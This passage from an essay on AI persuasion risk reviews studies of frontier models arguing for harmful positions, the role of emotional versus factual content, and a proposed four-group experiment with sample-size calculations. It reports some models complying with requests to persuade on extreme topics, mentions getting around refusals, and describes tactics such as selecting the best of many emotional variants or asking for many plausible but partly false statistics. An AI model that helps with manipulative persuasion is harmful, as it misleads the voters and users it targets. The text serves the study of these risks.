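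Some tests involve no human participants. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, measured whether models agree to argue for harmful positions such as radicalisation. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so on the most clearly harmful subjects, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. In August 2025, even the most cautious model they tested tried to persuade in about a quarter of such cases. Because these results measure willingness rather than skill, a model that always complies may still persuade poorly, and one that refuses may be very persuasive if someone gets around the refusal.

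A text test that finds little persuasion risk doesn't show that voice and video are safe. OpenAI treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of it, and the same caution applies here. A voice can tremble, hesitate or sound like a relative, and a listener may find it harder to hang up on a crying caller than to close a chat window. Recorded video has a small advantage over transcripts, but this doesn't settle how persuasive a live AI voice or video would be, because a recording can't respond to the viewer.

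Speech could also make AI less persuasive. In the comparison with expert humans, the AI's replies averaged 294 words. At a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, one reply would take about two minutes, and seven would take almost 14. A spoken conversation would therefore have room for far fewer claims, and the AI lost about a third of its effect when the researchers made it write shorter, slower messages. We don't know whether the voice would make up for the lost claims.

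### Is emotional content overrated?

Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review made the original case for doubting that vivid content persuades. Later evidence on opinions mostly supports them, since storytelling chatbots did no better than chatbots without special instructions, and video added only 2 or 3 points to a transcript. Tappin's argument about exposure also supports their view. Tadepalli goes further and doubts that AI persuasion of any kind has had much effect outside experiments. If these doubts are justified, a company that spends its testing budget on emotional stories is testing the wrong thing.

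The best reply is that all this evidence concerns averages, and a campaign doesn't have to use an average message. Suppose an operator has an AI write 20 emotional versions of an appeal. On average they persuade as well as the plain version, but their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the operator tests each version on 500 people and picks the winner, that version should do about 3.5 points better than the plain one.

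But the operator could also generate 20 plain versions and pick the best. Picking the best favours emotional messages only if they vary more than plain ones in how well they work. The wide prediction intervals from the laboratory studies show that the gap between emotional and plain messages varies a great deal, but they don't show which kind varies more.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a companion chatbot moved 1% of its users by 50 points and left everyone else unchanged, the average effect would be half a point. Among a million users, 10,000 would change their minds drastically, but an experiment would need about 14,000 people in each group to detect the half-point average reliably.

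### Is it underrated?

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected strongly to OpenAI dropping persuasion from the framework. He considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first version and thought other companies should have copied it. He also criticised defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail. That criticism was mainly about autonomous AI, but it also applies to emotional influence through a long relationship with an AI, which nobody has tested well.

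Kowal and colleagues add that AI makes persuasion cheap enough to attempt on a very large scale. Even a weak emotional message could do damage if nothing limits how often people receive it. The 54 experts who rated disinformation threats ranked fake video above fake text, but none of these people argues specifically that emotion makes AI dangerous.

However, a lack of evidence is a better reason for more research than for alarm. When researchers tested prolonged influence, eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment by about 1 point. Messages that are easy to produce also compete for the same limited attention, so a thousand sad stories don't have a thousand times the effect of one. And a company that treated strong feeling as a warning sign would flag hospital fundraising and honest warnings about drink-driving along with propaganda.

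The case for concern is stronger for outcomes other than opinion. Emotional appeals gathered signatures at least as well as facts about the issue did, and deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers doubted the videos. A company that measures only whether people agree with a policy would miss both effects.

### Plausible facts may be the larger hazard

The *Science* experiments suggest that someone who wants to mislead voters would do better to ask a chatbot for statistics, many of which may be wrong, than for a tearful story. A list of 25 precise figures looks helpful, so readers are less likely to recognise it as an attempt to sway them, and few will check more than one or two of the figures.

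Counting manipulative cues would not detect this. Google DeepMind's framework avoids the problem only if the company judges the level by changes in people's beliefs and behaviour rather than the tone of the transcript. Article 5's reference to deceptive techniques could cover deliberate falsehoods, but a model that makes errors because its operator asked for more evidence may not be deceiving anyone on purpose.

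Honest debate is supposed to change minds with facts, and factual claims, unlike feelings, can be checked. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive, so a developer might be able to remove many of those claims without weakening legitimate arguments. But fact-checking wouldn't catch a chatbot that presented 25 true facts in favour of a policy and omitted every fact against it.

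The most worrying cases combine false claims with emotional content. A fake video of soldiers shooting children is distressing, but it also misleads viewers about what happened, and they would still be misled if the gore were removed.

### The missing experiment

An experiment with four groups could separate the effects of vividness and information, which the existing chatbot studies cannot do. Researchers would prepare 20 verified claims about each policy and randomly assign participants to a chatbot that makes either 5 or all 20 of them, in either plain or vivid form.

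Both forms would state the same facts, as in the fairer comparison of the Mill Road appeals. The vivid form would add only sensory and emotional detail, and the plain form would add neutral sentences to match its length. A count of claims and a placebo question would show whether the two forms conveyed the same information.

The analysis would estimate

support afterwards = a + b₁V + b₂M + b₃(V × M) + b₄(support beforehand) + error,

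where V is 1 for vivid versions and M is 1 for versions with many claims. Here b₁ is the effect of vividness when there are few claims, b₂ is the effect of adding claims in plain form, and b₃ shows how much the effect of vividness changes when there are many. The invented figures below show how different theories would look, as points of added support compared with no conversation.

| If this is true | Few, plain | Few, vivid | Many, plain | Many, vivid |
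|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only information matters | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Vividness adds a fixed amount | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Vividness replaces missing facts | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Vividness distracts from facts | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The third row would matter most to a propagandist with no good evidence because, if it is correct, a vivid story would persuade people as well as a long list of facts.

The number of people needed depends on how much ratings vary for other reasons. Suppose the standard deviation is 25 points, but people's ratings before and after the conversation correlate at 0.8. Adjusting for the first rating then leaves a residual standard deviation of

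25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two groups at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / Δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a 1-point difference, n is 2 × 7.84 × 225, or about 3,500 people in each group. A 2-point difference needs a quarter as many, about 880. Without the rating beforehand, detecting a 1-point difference would take 9,800 people per group.

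The four-group design needs fewer people because every participant helps answer both questions. About 7,060 participants, with 1,764 in each group, would give 3,528 vivid conversations to compare with 3,528 plain ones. If vividness made no difference, the result would typically rule out an average advantage of more than about 0.7 points. Google DeepMind recruited more people than this for its study of manipulation.

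It is harder to test whether vividness has a different effect with few claims than with many. With the same 7,060 people, researchers could reliably detect this difference, b₃, only if it were at least 2 points. To detect a difference of 1 point, they would need about 28,000 people.

Researchers would also need to test many policies. Suppose the true advantage of vividness varies across policies with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of detecting an average advantage of 1 point across policies in general would fall from 80% to about 28% with ten policies, but only to about 74% with 200. The *Science* experiments used 707 positions, so testing 200 policies is feasible.

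The same participants could then decide whether to sign a real petition. If about half signed, the experiment could detect a difference of 3.3 percentage points in signing rates between the vivid and plain versions, about the same as the advantage emotional appeals seemed to have over facts about the issue. A second survey a month later would test whether people remember vivid details longer, as the mock trial with the guacamole suggests they might.

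Researchers could test voice as well without recruiting more people. Half of each group would read the chatbot's words and the other half would hear a synthetic voice speak them, making eight groups of about 880. That would still leave about 3,500 people each for text and voice. Testing a companion that people have trusted for a year would take much longer, and researchers would first have to decide whether it is ethical to try to manipulate someone through a relationship that matters to them.
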